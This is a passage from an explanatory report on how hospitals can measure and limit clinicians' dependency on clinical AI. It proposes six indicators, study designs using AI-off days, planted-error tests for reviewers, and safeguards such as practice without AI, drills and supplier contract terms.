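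Maintaining human skills is easier for hospitals than for airlines in one respect: a hospital can keep some skills in a small group of clinicians, as long as patients can wait until one of them is available. An airliner carries only two or three pilots and cannot call for another in mid-air, so each pilot needs the full set of skills.

### The accountants who lost their software

Pilots still have their autopilots, but a Finnish accounting case shows what can happen when an organisation permanently removes its automation. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, its accountants had used specialised software (not AI) to manage fixed assets, the long-lasting property whose cost a firm spreads over several years.

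This is complicated in Finland because a firm can record the cost differently in its accounts and its tax returns, and unadjusted differences build up over time. The program calculated both sets of figures and filled in the tax forms. It worked so well that the accountants stopped thinking about what it did. They rarely opened its built-in explanations, and they got little out of training on new tax rules because they knew the supplier would build the changes into the software.

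In 2015, the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that did much less. The accountants asked for certain features, but the firm ignored some of their requests, and they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old program had done. The new system lacked the step that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, a step one accountant remembered people calling a "luxury feature". Months later, the accountants noticed that the numbers in the balance sheet did not match, and found that two years of allocations were missing.

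The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and rebuilding the old program's tax form in a spreadsheet. They checked their new calculations against past results, which they could still look up in the old program. They also wrote manuals for each other and paid the program's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. One accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets on the side, now spent most of her time on them.

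The accountants' manager was deeply frustrated by the decision to drop the program, but he also thought it might be good for them to have to understand the work again. He still wanted more automation because profit margins in accounting were thin.

Lenharo writes that the accountants in the study had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The researchers did 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems, and nobody tested their skills. Those three were the manager and two accountants. One accountant had lost skills, while the other had never learnt to do the work without the program (never-skilling).

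The case still shows that people can forget what their software does, as well as how to do the work themselves. A hospital replacing a deterioration score could make the same mistake if the old tool checked for something that nobody remembered to request in the new one.

Recovery would probably be harder in a hospital than it was for the accountants. They could correct their figures two years late, but a doctor can't go back and treat a cancer two years earlier. The accountants' mistake eventually showed up in the balance sheet, whereas a missed cancer may leave no trace in the hospital's records. The accountants could relearn much of the work from written rules, while a radiologist learns to read scans by looking at thousands of them. But fixed assets were a minor task that only a few people handled, and a hospital that lost an important tool would usually have many more clinicians to share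 what they remembered.

### A test for one skill

A hospital can decide whether to keep a skill by estimating how often the AI will fail, how much harm would follow, how fast staff could regain the skill, and what keeping it costs. The first three combine into a rough formula:

harm avoided per year = failures per year × days without cover per failure × harm per day

"Days without cover" are days when patients have neither a working AI nor someone who can do its job. In an outage, they continue until the AI returns or staff regain the skill, whichever comes first. In a silent failure, they also include the time before anyone notices. Keeping the skill is worthwhile if it prevents enough harm to justify the expense and any worse care patients receive while staff practise without AI.

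How quickly staff could relearn a skill can matter more than anything else in deciding whether to maintain it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a supplier permanently withdraws a tool and the hospital finds no replacement. If staff could regain the skill in two weeks, the hospital should expect an average of 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 days a year with neither the tool nor the skill. If they needed two years, the average would be 0.05 × 730 = 36.5 days. The AI is equally reliable in both cases, but the skill that takes two years to regain is worth about 50 times as much to keep.

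Under the formula, a better AI does not always make a skill less valuable. If the chance of losing the AI halves, but staff get so little practice that they need twice as long to regain the skill, the expected number of days without cover stays the same.

Here is the test applied to two skills. The answers are judgements, and a real hospital would have to replace them with its own figures:

| | Recognising sepsis without a risk score | Planning radiotherapy without AI |
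|---|---|---|
| How likely is the AI to fail? | Very likely to miss some patients, often silently | Likely to have outages, but staff would notice them |
| How much harm would follow? | A delay of hours can kill | Most new patients can wait a day or two |
| How fast could staff regain the skill? | Slowly, because they need to see many sick patients | Perhaps in weeks if they once had it, but much more slowly if they never did |
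| What does keeping it cost? | Little, because nurses examine patients anyway | More, because plans take longer without AI |

Every nurse and doctor on a ward should be able to recognise sepsis without a score. Even the newer Epic model missed four in ten cases at the alert thresholds its evaluators used, so staff need the skill also when the software is working normally. They can't leave recognition to a specialist, because somebody has to suspect sepsis before calling one.

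A radiotherapy department needs enough people who can still plan quickly without AI to cover urgent cases, such as a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, which can paralyse a patient if treatment waits. Not everyone has to stay that fast. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, dosimetrists could still make a plan from scratch after months with the AI, though more slowly, so it is reasonable to let most of them lose speed for now. It will be much less reasonable once most of the department has only ever planned with AI, because those staff would have to learn the skill from the beginning instead of relearning it in weeks.

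## How could dependency be measured?

As of December 2026, no validated measure of a health system's dependency on clinical AI appears to be in wide use. Researchers have developed questionnaires about individuals' dependence on AI, mostly for students, and several ways to measure reliance in experiments. A hospital would learn more from six separate indicators of how well its staff work without the AI, whether they would notice its errors, and how quickly they could stop it and carry on. These indicators are a proposal that nobody has validated as a set. Some need only a spreadsheet or a drill, but measuring whether staff have lost skill takes a carefully designed study.

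### Why usage figures and surveys fall short

A usage rate measures how often staff use a tool, but it is weak evidence of whether they could manage without it. Usage figures also miss tools staff obtain themselves. HealthManagement (2026) cites a finding that 78% of AI users across industries bring their own tools to work.

Satisfaction surveys are an unreliable measure of dependency because people can be very happy with a tool whether or not they depend on it. They can also misjudge what it does for them. HealthManagement cites a study in which clinicians thought AI had saved them more documentation time than objective measurements showed.

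Asking clinicians about overreliance doesn't measure dependency well. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of 57 clinicians agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks to patients, but a doctor can believe this and still miss the AI's mistakes.

Dependence questionnaires come closer to measuring dependency. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* used nine questions from a 22-question scale that researchers validated among Chinese university students. Some cover whether students struggle to finish academic work without AI and whether they feel uncomfortable when it is unavailable. *The association between AI dependence, AI literacy, and critical thinking ability* used a 12-question version with nursing interns, and *Academic AI overreliance scale* reports early tests of a scale for health-science students.

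Such questionnaires might identify people who would struggle without AI, although people often misjudge their own skills. The questionnaires can't measure a hospital's dependency, because a hospital could employ excellent radiologists who all score low for dependence and still have too few of them to read its scans without AI.

### Published measures of overreliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cannot distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who had already reached the same answer. Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then count how often they switch.

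*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two refinements that also consider whether the person or the AI was right. Appropriateness of reliance uses proportions. In the dermatology study of real AI mistakes, for example, doctors who were wrong when the AI was right corrected themselves in 110 of 171 decisions (64%), and those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 31 of 48 (65%). Technology dominance uses odds ratios to compare first and final answers.

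These measures suit experiments in which people make one decision at a time and each decision has a known right answer. They work less well for language models. A doctor may exchange ten messages with a chatbot before deciding anything, and a draft note can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much users edit a draft, whether they open the sources it cites, and how often they accept planted errors. They do not test these suggestions in the paper.

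Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose four measures and say that none is sufficient alone. The most useful for hospitals is what they call the human cognitive drift rate:

drift rate = (later unassisted performance − earlier unassisted performance) ÷ time between the tests

A negative rate means people are getting worse at working without AI. But the formula has no comparison group, so a change in patients could look like a loss of skill.

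Di Santi and Florida's dependency ratio is less helpful because it leaves out how well the person performs alone. It divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and the AI together. If the AI scores 90% and the pair scores 92%, the ratio is 0.98, whether the doctor alone would score 91% or 50%. Yet only the first doctor could manage well without the AI. Di Santi and Florida have tested their measures only in a computer simulation.

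### Six indicators for a hospital

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unassisted performance | Change in staff's score without AI, minus the change in a comparison group that has not used it | Sessions with the AI off, or tests on archived cases | Needs a comparison group and a great many cases |
| Workload ratio | Human work needed without the AI ÷ human work available | Activity records and rotas | Staff who look available may be busy elsewhere |
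| Catch rate | Known-wrong outputs that reviewers correct ÷ known-wrong outputs they review | Planted errors and the AI's past mistakes | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Detection time | Confirmed cases needed to detect a stated fall in accuracy ÷ confirmed cases checked per year | Independent readings and patient outcomes | Assumes that the check finds every case and that somebody analyses the results |
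| Stopping time | Time from the first report of a suspected fault to safe manual working | Drills and real incidents | A drill on a quiet day gives a flattering result |
| Supplier share | Critical tasks that rely on the most-used AI supplier ÷ all critical tasks | Contracts, and suppliers' lists of the services they use | Different products may secretly share a language model |

A workload ratio above 1 means that staff could not keep up without the AI. For example, the breast screening programme that cut its reading staff to match a 44% saving in workload would have a ratio of 1.79.

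The override rate, the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject, is harder to interpret than the catch rate, though hospitals' software may already record it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sensibly recommends monitoring overrides once a tool is in use, but a low rate can mean either that the AI is usually right or that clinicians aren't checking its outputs. The catch rate avoids this ambiguity because the hospital already knows which outputs are wrong. If the output is a score, the hospital also has to decide in advance how large an error counts as wrong, as Savardi and colleagues did for residents' chest X-ray scores.

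Detection time means little unless the hospital specifies how large a drop in the AI's performance it wants to detect. The hospital should also be wary of relying on incident reports. AHRQ warns that existing safety systems may not capture AI errors without adjustment, partly because a wrong output can look plausible.

Stopping time should end only when patients are receiving safe care without the AI, because it may take a minute to switch off the software but a week to find enough people to do its work.

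To measure the supplier share, the hospital should list its critical tasks, such as those where a day's interruption would endanger patients, before it checks which supplier it uses most. Otherwise, it can easily leave out tasks that depend on that supplier.

### A better study of unassisted performance

Suppose eight hospitals plan to introduce polyp-detection software for colonoscopy. For three months before any of them starts using it, they record how often their doctors find adenomas. They then draw lots for the order in which they start, with two starting each quarter. Once a hospital has the software, a computer randomly chooses days when the software stays off. Staff book patients before they know which days those are, and record any later swaps.

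Researchers can now compare doctors' unassisted performance at hospitals that have the AI with performance at hospitals still waiting for it. Say detection without AI falls from 28% to 22% at the hospitals that have started, and from 28% to 24% at those still waiting:

(22 − 28) − (24 − 28) = −2 percentage points

A simple before-and-after study would have blamed the AI for all six points. Most of that fall would have happened anyway.

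This design would resolve many of the doubts about the Polish study. The suspension of Poland's screening programme would have affected the waiting hospitals too, as would the season, which Sánchez lists among the possible explanations for the fall. Drawing lots would also make it unlikely that the first hospitals to start had all just had an unusually good quarter, though with only eight hospitals it could still happen. The computer's record of AI-off days would address Zhou's uncertainty about whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly allocated.

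The waiting hospitals would also help with the Norwegian study's main problem, which is that doctors may improve or decline over time regardless of AI, as Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge. The less experienced group did the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first. Testing similar doctors at waiting hospitals would indicate how much that group would have improved without the software.

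Researchers would still have to adjust for patient mix, because randomly choosing AI-off days does not make this year's patients resemble last year's. In Norway, 26% of the less experienced doctors' patients had inflammatory bowel disease in the first phase, compared with 15% in the last. Across those two phases, these doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 19% of patients with the disease and in 33% of patients who came because of symptoms. Their overall detection rate would therefore have risen even if their skill had not changed.

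Researchers need to measure inspection time with particular care. The Norwegian registry had withdrawal times only for patients who had no biopsy or polyp removal, so Pedersen and colleagues left withdrawal time out of their main analysis. A new study could time the inspection and pause the clock while the doctor removes a polyp. If doctors hurried only at hospitals with AI, perhaps because managers had booked more patients, researchers would have found an effect of introducing the software that was unrelated to lost skill.

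Scattered AI-off days test how doctors perform when they switch back and forth. Some doctors should also work without AI for several weeks, so that researchers can see whether a decline lasts. How quickly their detection recovers would help distinguish a lapse in attention from a loss of skill. In the Japanese study, the mixed use of AI made it hard to distinguish the software's direct effect from skills that doctors might have gained by using it, as Okumura and colleagues write in their *Reply to Henry and East*.

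Choosing the days at random matters because clinicians might otherwise choose easy ones. One doctor in Ehsan and colleagues' radiotherapy study made at least one treatment plan a week without AI, as a way of "sharpening the blade". This is probably good practice, but it would be a poor test of dependency if she did it only for straightforward patients.

A comparison group also makes the study much larger. With the usual standards (a two-sided 5% test and 80% power), the number of colonoscopies needed in each group and period is roughly:

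n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [sum of p(1 − p)] ÷ (difference)²

Here p is the detection rate in each group and period being compared. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in a before-and-after study takes about 810 colonoscopies in each period, or 1,620 in total. Adding a comparison group that stays at 28% raises this to about 1,700 in each period for each group, or 6,800 in total. Either design would need more if doctors' results varied a lot from month to month.

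Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, which takes nearly 1,400 colonoscopies per phase. The 13 doctors together did enough, but the study reported the two experience groups separately. The less experienced group did 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and 476 in the last, so analyzing that group alone gave less than a 50% chance of detecting a change of that size.

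Colonoscopy is one of the easier areas in which to measure dependency because adenomas are common. A radiologist who reads 1,000 screening mammograms without AI might see only five cancers, so a hospital would have to test her on a set of archived mammograms that contains many more cancers. She would probably search harder than usual because she knew it was a test. That would inflate her score, but it should have less effect on the change in her score between two similar tests.

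Using archived cases also avoids withholding a useful tool from patients. van de Sande and colleagues suggest auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling practice without AI in either routine work or simulation. Simulation seems better where good trials have found that the AI helps patients.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital can measure the catch rate by giving reviewers some outputs that it knows are wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues did this. Radiologists followed the AI's manipulated output in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first, and wrongly changed their minds in 61 of 180 (34%) when they read the image before seeing the output. Their catch rate was therefore about two-thirds either way. Explanations of the AI's output roughly halved both kinds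 of error, a better result than most earlier studies of explanations would suggest.

The catch rate depends on which kinds of error a hospital plants. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study which suggests that readers may dismiss an AI's false alarms. A hospital that planted only false alarms could therefore get a high catch rate and learn little about whether its radiologists notice when the AI misses a cancer.

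Even well-chosen planted errors can be too easy. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on answers an AI produced by querying a database. Some checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and others stopped 70% to 90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had actually given. Software checks are a loose analogy for doctors, but the gap is a good reason to also test doctors on the clinical AI's own past mistakes, such as mammograms it cleared that were later found to show cancer.

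The same system also withheld at least a third of the correct answers in the test. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so hospitals should report both the share of errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. They should also report results by reviewers' experience. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that in the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong advice, moderately experienced readers were right only 24.8% of the time, hardly better than novices.

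The safest place for these tests is a separate copy of the software with archived cases, where a wrong answer can't reach a patient. Staff will know it is a test, though, and may be more careful than usual. A more realistic option is to put fictitious patients on the normal worklist, as long as the system blocks any orders, letters or appointments for them and someone removes them afterwards. Fictitious patients also take reading time that real patients need, so the hospital should keep their number small.

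Changing the AI's output for a real patient is much harder to justify. At the least, another clinician should already have recorded the right answer and should correct the error before anyone acts on it. Hospitals shouldn't do this in urgent cases, where even a short delay could cause harm. Whichever method they use, staff should know in advance that planted errors will appear, though not where, and each reviewer should learn afterwards what they missed. The hospital also has to keep the planted errors out of any data it uses to retrain the AI.

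### One hospital, six results

A hypothetical hospital screens 20,000 women a year for breast cancer. Its AI is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for less than nine hours a year. The AI found 90% of cancers when the hospital last evaluated it, and 92% of staff say they are satisfied with it. Managers see these figures every month.

Here are its results on the six indicators:

| Indicator | What the hospital found | Result |
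|---|---|---|
| Change in unassisted performance | Its radiologists' sensitivity fell from 80% to 74%; the comparison group's fell from 80% to 79% | −5 points |
| Workload ratio | 40,000 readings needed without AI; capacity for 25,000 | 1.6 |
| Catch rate | Reviewers caught 22 of 40 planted errors, and overturned 3 of 160 correct outputs | 55% |
| Detection time | 69 confirmed cancers needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80%; independent checks find 10 a year | 6.9 years |
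| Stopping time | 40 minutes to switch the AI off, but nine days to restore double reading | 9 days |
| Supplier share | Six of ten critical tasks rely on the same company's language model | 60% |

Although the AI's uptime is excellent, the hospital depends on it in both senses. It can't read all its mammograms to the old standard without the AI, and it can't tell whether the AI is still accurate. If sensitivity fell to 80%, managers could go on reporting 90% for almost seven years.

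The supplier share was also easy to miss, because according to the hospital's contracts, no company supplies AI for more than three of the ten tasks. The hospital discovered the shared language model only when it asked each supplier what its product ran on.

The five-point drop in unassisted performance is the least certain result. If each group read 400 mammograms with cancer in each test, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the radiologists may not have lost any skill. Even then, the hospital would depend on its AI, because the workload ratio would still be 1.6.

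A hospital should report all six results and set a minimum for each, even though managers will probably ask for one overall score. An average would hide the most serious problems. Suppose hospitals score each indicator out of 100. A hospital that gets 75 on all six averages 75, and so does one that gets 90 on five and zero on detection time. The second hospital could stop a faulty AI quickly and carry on without it, but it would never know that it needed to.

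### Gaming, small numbers and small hospitals

Every indicator can be gamed. A hospital can raise its catch rate by planting obvious errors or warning staff beforehand. It can schedule its stopping drill for a day when extra radiologists are working, or improve its workload ratio by counting staff who already have full clinics. An outside body could prevent some of this by choosing the test cases and the date of the drill. Hospitals would also have much less reason to game the indicators if they used the results to find problems rather than to rank themselves or discipline staff.

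Even a hospital that reports its results honestly can draw the wrong conclusion from small numbers. One of the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 32 of 112 patients before using AI and in 4 of 14 after it was removed. Both rates are 28.6%, but this is weak evidence that the doctor's performance stayed the same, because 4 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The invented hospital's catch rate of 55% is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 40% to 69%. Hospitals should publish the counts as well as the percentages, and be very cautious about judging an individual doctor on such small numbers.

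A small hospital can work out its workload ratio, supplier share and detection time in an afternoon if it has the records, and it can test its stopping time with a drill. A planted-error test like the one above involves reading 200 outputs, which takes a little over three hours at a minute each. Measuring unassisted performance takes much longer. If one in five of the test mammograms shows cancer, getting 400 readings of cancers requires 2,000 readings in total. These take about 33 hours at the same pace, and the hospital has to repeat the measurement at least once.

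Small hospitals could share test cases and pool their results to estimate how unassisted performance is changing across a region. Each hospital would still need to calculate its own workload ratio, counting a neighbour's spare radiologists only if the two hospitals have agreed to share them.

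## What can a health system do to keep its capacity?

A health system can keep its capacity if clinicians regularly practise without AI, if someone independently checks a sample of the AI's work, and if staff know in advance who can stop a tool and how they will work without it. These safeguards are mostly sensible but untested. As of December 2026, no trial appears to have shown that any of them prevents deskilling in practising doctors.

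Researchers still disagree about how serious deskilling is. Sánchez reviewed the research in October 2026 and found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wrote a commentary on that study, recommends performance monitoring, education and regular sessions without AI, but says there is no simple solution (The Decoder, *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*).

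The most official advice comes from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025) makes six recommendations, each supported by at least 90% of the experts who voted. But the recommendations rest on expert opinion, because there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence.

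### Working without AI

The obvious way to keep a skill is to use it. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) want hospitals to schedule practice sessions for trainees without digital aids, and to accept some inefficiency and risk as part of learning. Accepting risk is reasonable in a simulator but harder to defend when a patient bears it.

The Polish study gives reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI preserves doctors' skills. Its endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their unassisted detection still fell. If the AI caused the fall, alternating between days with and without it does not protect doctors' skills and may even harm them. But the Japanese endoscopists also alternated and did not get worse.

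Longer periods without AI might work better, since the Norwegian doctors did about as well as before once the software was completely gone. Mori and colleagues suggest that a hospital might need such a period to measure how AI has affected doctors' ability, but nobody has tested whether it restores skill.

How much patients are harmed by losing an AI tool depends on how much the tool helps. A month without AI would probably have done very little harm to the experienced Norwegian doctors' patients. The less experienced doctors gained more from the software, so a month without it could have meant missing polyps in a few patients out of every hundred.

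### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

A hospital can also hide the AI's output until the clinician has entered her own finding, then show it and let her change her mind. She practises on every case, and the patient still gets the benefit of the AI. The hospital can store her first answers and use them as an independent check on the AI.

Those readings may be a little worse than her best, because a radiologist who knows the AI's answer is one click away might search less carefully.

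Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't reliably stop them from following wrong advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, it made almost no difference. It can also make clinicians reluctant to change their answer. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study answered first and then often rejected correct advice. Mori and colleagues call this tendency conservatism bias and say there is no established way to eliminate it or the other biases that affect how doctors use AI.

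The case is stronger for trainees, because they need the practice most. CHEST Physician, a publication for lung specialists, advises trainees to summarise the patient's problem, list the possible diagnoses and make a plan before they consult AI.

This adds a little time per case for images and written diagnoses, but it does not suit every tool. Polyp-detection software has to mark the video while the camera is moving, and a doctor who wrote her own note before reading the AI scribe's draft would not need the scribe.

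### Simulation and archived cases

Simulation lets clinicians practise working without AI at no risk to patients. Some evidence suggests that AI can also help to teach skills that people keep when it is switched off. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes trainees who learnt to stitch wounds in kidney tissue with a surgical robot, some of them following a path based on experts' movements. Those trainees still did better than the others in three test sessions without the guidance, and they were ahead on six key measures at the final assessment. This is encouraging evidence about learning a manual skill in a laboratory, but it doesn't show whether simulation would maintain an experienced radiologist's skills after five years of working with AI.

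Radiologists can practice reading images on archived cases, a form of simulation that takes little time. At a minute each, a radiologist can read a set of 200 mammograms in a little over three hours. If 40 of them show cancer, the set contains as many cancers as 8,000 ordinary screening examinations. She also learns immediately which cancers she missed. Someone has to assemble the set and replace it before radiologists remember the answers.

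### When trainees should start using AI

Under staged access, trainees must show they can do a task alone before they get AI help with it. Bruce Levy, who directs a clinical informatics training programme at Geisinger in Pennsylvania, asks in HealthExec's *Immersing new docs in all things AI* whether residents should know how to write a clinical note before an algorithm helps them.

In the European vote, 93% agreed that endoscopists need basic competence before they use AI. Mori and colleagues concede that no evidence directly supports this requirement. They make no recommendation on whether training should include AI from the start or only later.

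Pedersen and colleagues seem to give conflicting advice. They recommend giving polyp-detection software to trainees and early-career doctors first, because those doctors gained most from it. But every doctor in that study had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so a training programme could follow both recommendations by teaching the basics without AI and introducing it soon afterwards.

Until then, patients could still benefit from the software if the supervisor watches a screen with the AI's markings while the trainee watches one without them, and speaks up if the trainee misses a polyp. This would take a second screen and an attentive supervisor, and it still needs testing. El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out that trainees often know more about the technology than their teachers, so supervisors may need training too.

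### Does practice without AI harm patients?

The main objection to practising without AI on real patients is that it withholds a better tool from them. The Swedish screening trial gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and, to keep the old routine alive, has two radiologists read 5,000 of the mammograms without AI. Those 5,000 women have 25 cancers, and sensitivity in the trial was 6.7 percentage points lower without AI:

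25 × 0.067 ≈ 1.7 fewer cancers found at screening

Not every delayed diagnosis does harm, so this does not mean 1.7 deaths. Still, a woman whose cancer the programme missed could fairly ask why her mammogram was read without AI.

Suppose the practice prevents a five-point fall in the radiologists' unassisted sensitivity, and the programme has a 5% chance each year of losing its AI for the whole year. In a year without AI, the practice would help radiologists find 12.5 more of the 250 cancers. Averaged over all years, that is about 0.6 more cancers found a year, far fewer than the 1.7 missed each year because of the practice. The gain would match the loss only if the yearly chance of losing the AI were about 13%, or if the practice prevented a fall in sensitivity of about 13 points. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the objection is right about routine screening without AI,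 unless the programme expects to lose its AI often or expects its radiologists' unassisted skill to decline a lot.

Fortunately, there are ways to practise that cost patients less:

| Option for 5,000 women | Effect on cancers found at screening | Extra radiologist time |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readings, no AI | About 1.7 fewer | 73 hours |
| Usual AI-supported reading, with the AI's output hidden until the radiologist has answered | Probably a small loss at most, but untested | 16 hours, at ten seconds per reading |
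| Usual AI-supported reading, plus one human reading without AI | No loss, and perhaps a few more found | 83 hours, plus about an hour per extra recall |
| Usual AI-supported reading, plus 200 archived cases for each radiologist | No loss | Just over 3 hours per radiologist |

Hiding the AI's output until radiologists have recorded their own reading looks like the best value, though it might lose some of the AI's benefit. If radiologists then rejected a third of the prompts that would have helped them, the programme would find about 0.6 fewer cancers, rather than 1.7 fewer. A system like the Swedish one also uses the AI's score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The programme would therefore have to mix high-risk and low-risk images in the same list, or radiologists would know roughly what the score was before they read the image.

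The objection is weaker for tools that help less, such as Michigan's old sepsis alerts. A hospital should know how much a tool helps its patients before deciding how to practise without it.

### Checking samples, naming an owner and reporting errors

Random sampling is ordinary quality control. A computer randomly picks one mammogram in ten, a radiologist reads it without seeing the AI's output, and a consensus meeting settles any disagreement. For the 50,000-woman programme, this is the extra reading in the table above, so the same 83 hours provide both a check on the AI and some practice for radiologists. But if ten radiologists share the work, each sees only two or three cancers a year in the sample, so they would still need archived cases to practise on.

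No trial appears to have shown how often such sampling catches a failing clinical AI tool, but checking against an independent source is easy to support. NYSNA, the New York nurses' union, reports that an AI thermometer on trial at Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn gave 30 intensive-care patients the same temperature. Nurses checked with ordinary thermometers and found that several had high fevers. A nurse looking after only one or two of those patients might not have noticed anything odd in the AI readings. This is one anecdote from a union sceptical of AI, but it shows why a hospital should keep a second way of measuring.

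The hospital had to run the trial because the nurses' contract requires it to consult them before fully introducing new technology. Without that clause, it might have put away the old thermometers before running a trial.

Every tool also needs a named owner, with a deputy, who receives the supplier's notices, checks the monitoring results, and must respond when someone reports a fault. The evidence for this is indirect. Safety leaders mostly did not know about the alert malfunctions that hospital staff had noticed, and one in six US hospitals was unsure who had developed its models. If an owner spends two hours a month on each tool, a hospital with nine tools would need 216 hours a year, or more than five working weeks. A hospital that can't spare that time probably has more tools than it can look after.

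The owner can only look after tools the hospital knows about. The AMA describes a rise in "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval because they want quicker ways to solve real problems. Banning them may achieve less than offering an approved tool that does the same job.

AHRQ recommends that hospitals define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their incident reports, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. A button beside the output would be easiest, as it could automatically attach the case and the software version to the report. AHRQ also wants patients to speak up if something in a visit summary looks wrong. This seems particularly useful for ambient scribes, because the patient knows what she told the doctor.

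Reporting is cheap, but it mostly catches errors that people can see, so a hospital needs sampling or automatic monitoring as well.

### Deciding when to stop

Mori and colleagues advise hospitals to track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI, and to consider removing the AI if they see unwanted effects. They don't say how large a fall should trigger this, so a hospital has to choose a number, which involves a trade-off.

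Take the earlier example of an AI tool that used to find 90% of cancers. The hospital checks it against 69 confirmed cancers and acts if the tool has missed too many:

| Act if the AI misses | Chance of a false alarm if it still finds 90% | Chance of acting if it now finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more of 69 | 15% | 91% |
| 12 or more of 69 | 4% | 75% |
| 14 or more of 69 | 1% | 52% |

A programme that can respond by adding human readings should set its trigger at 10, since a false alarm would mean only some overtime. One that would have to cancel clinics might prefer 12. Few programmes should choose 14, because it would miss the decline about half the time. Collecting 69 cancers can take years, so the hospital also needs faster triggers, such as a full day without an alert that normally appears often.

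Someone on duty must be allowed to act on the trigger. Toyota lets assembly-line workers stop the line when they see a fault. A hospital could similarly let any nurse or doctor ask for the AI to be paused, and require one on-call person to decide within the hour. This is easy to set up, but it will lead to some unnecessary pauses. The hospital should expect these and not punish staff for requesting them, or staff will stop asking.

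### Drills and spare staff

Aviation is the usual model for practising for failures. According to AHRQ, the spread of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s led pilots to miss warnings, trust the automation too much and lose manual skill. The industry responded with research, redesign, and training in both human judgment and the limits of automation. This experience is a good reason to try drills in hospitals, but it isn't evidence that they work there.

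"When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," Eric Poon of Duke Health says in Tanner. A drill can show whether staff are also unsafe without it. For example, a hospital could hide its AI sepsis score from one ward for a shift while a nurse elsewhere watches the score and phones if the ward overlooks a flagged patient. Patients keep most of the protection, and the hospital learns how many calls the nurse had to make. The drill mainly takes one nurse's shift, plus about an hour to discuss the results.

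Drills are of little use if no one is available to do the work. The programme that screens 50,000 women saves 44,000 readings a year with AI, or about 730 hours at a minute each. If it keeps half of that time as a reserve, it has about 370 hours a year, roughly a fifth of a full-time radiologist. In normal times, the reserve staff can do the 83 hours of independent reading and spend the rest on archived cases, drills and teaching.

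If the AI then fails, the programme drops this other work and needs about seven more hours of reading a week to return to two human readers. A few radiologists could cover the extra hours with overtime for months. This is perhaps the best value among the safeguards, although it would cost much more for a task that takes up most of a clinician's week.

### What to put in the contract

Some of a hospital's capacity depends on what its supplier has agreed to. A contract could cover:

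- Notice of changes. The supplier gives a month's warning of a new version, says what changed (including any underlying language model), and lets the hospital run the old and new versions side by side.
- Access to data. The hospital can export every output with its date, version and inputs, so that it can trace the affected patients after a silent failure.
- Exit. The supplier keeps the tool running for an agreed period after either side ends the contract, and the hospital can still look up old results afterwards.

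AHRQ supports part of this by telling hospitals to ask suppliers about known failure modes, data sources, model updates and limits on use. The argument for the rest comes from cases such as the Brigham searching through backup tapes and the Finnish accountants using their old program's results.

Getting a supplier to agree to these terms is harder than drafting them. The supplier may charge more for them or refuse, and a hospital whose AI comes with its record system can't easily threaten to switch suppliers. Even a good contract is little help if the supplier goes bankrupt.

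### What health systems do now

Brooklyn Hospital Center has one of the clearest rules, which is that staff must be able to do a task without AI before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Sam Amirfar, the hospital's chief medical and information officer, made this a condition of adopting AI across the organisation. The rule directly addresses never-skilling, where clinicians never learn a skill because AI does the task for them. But a doctor who could do the task when she started using AI may have lost the ability three years later, and the hospital would need to retest her to find out.

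*The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Banner's president of academic delivery worries that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Checking each tool separately makes sense, because a tool that marks polyps and one that writes the whole assessment deprive trainees of different kinds of practice.

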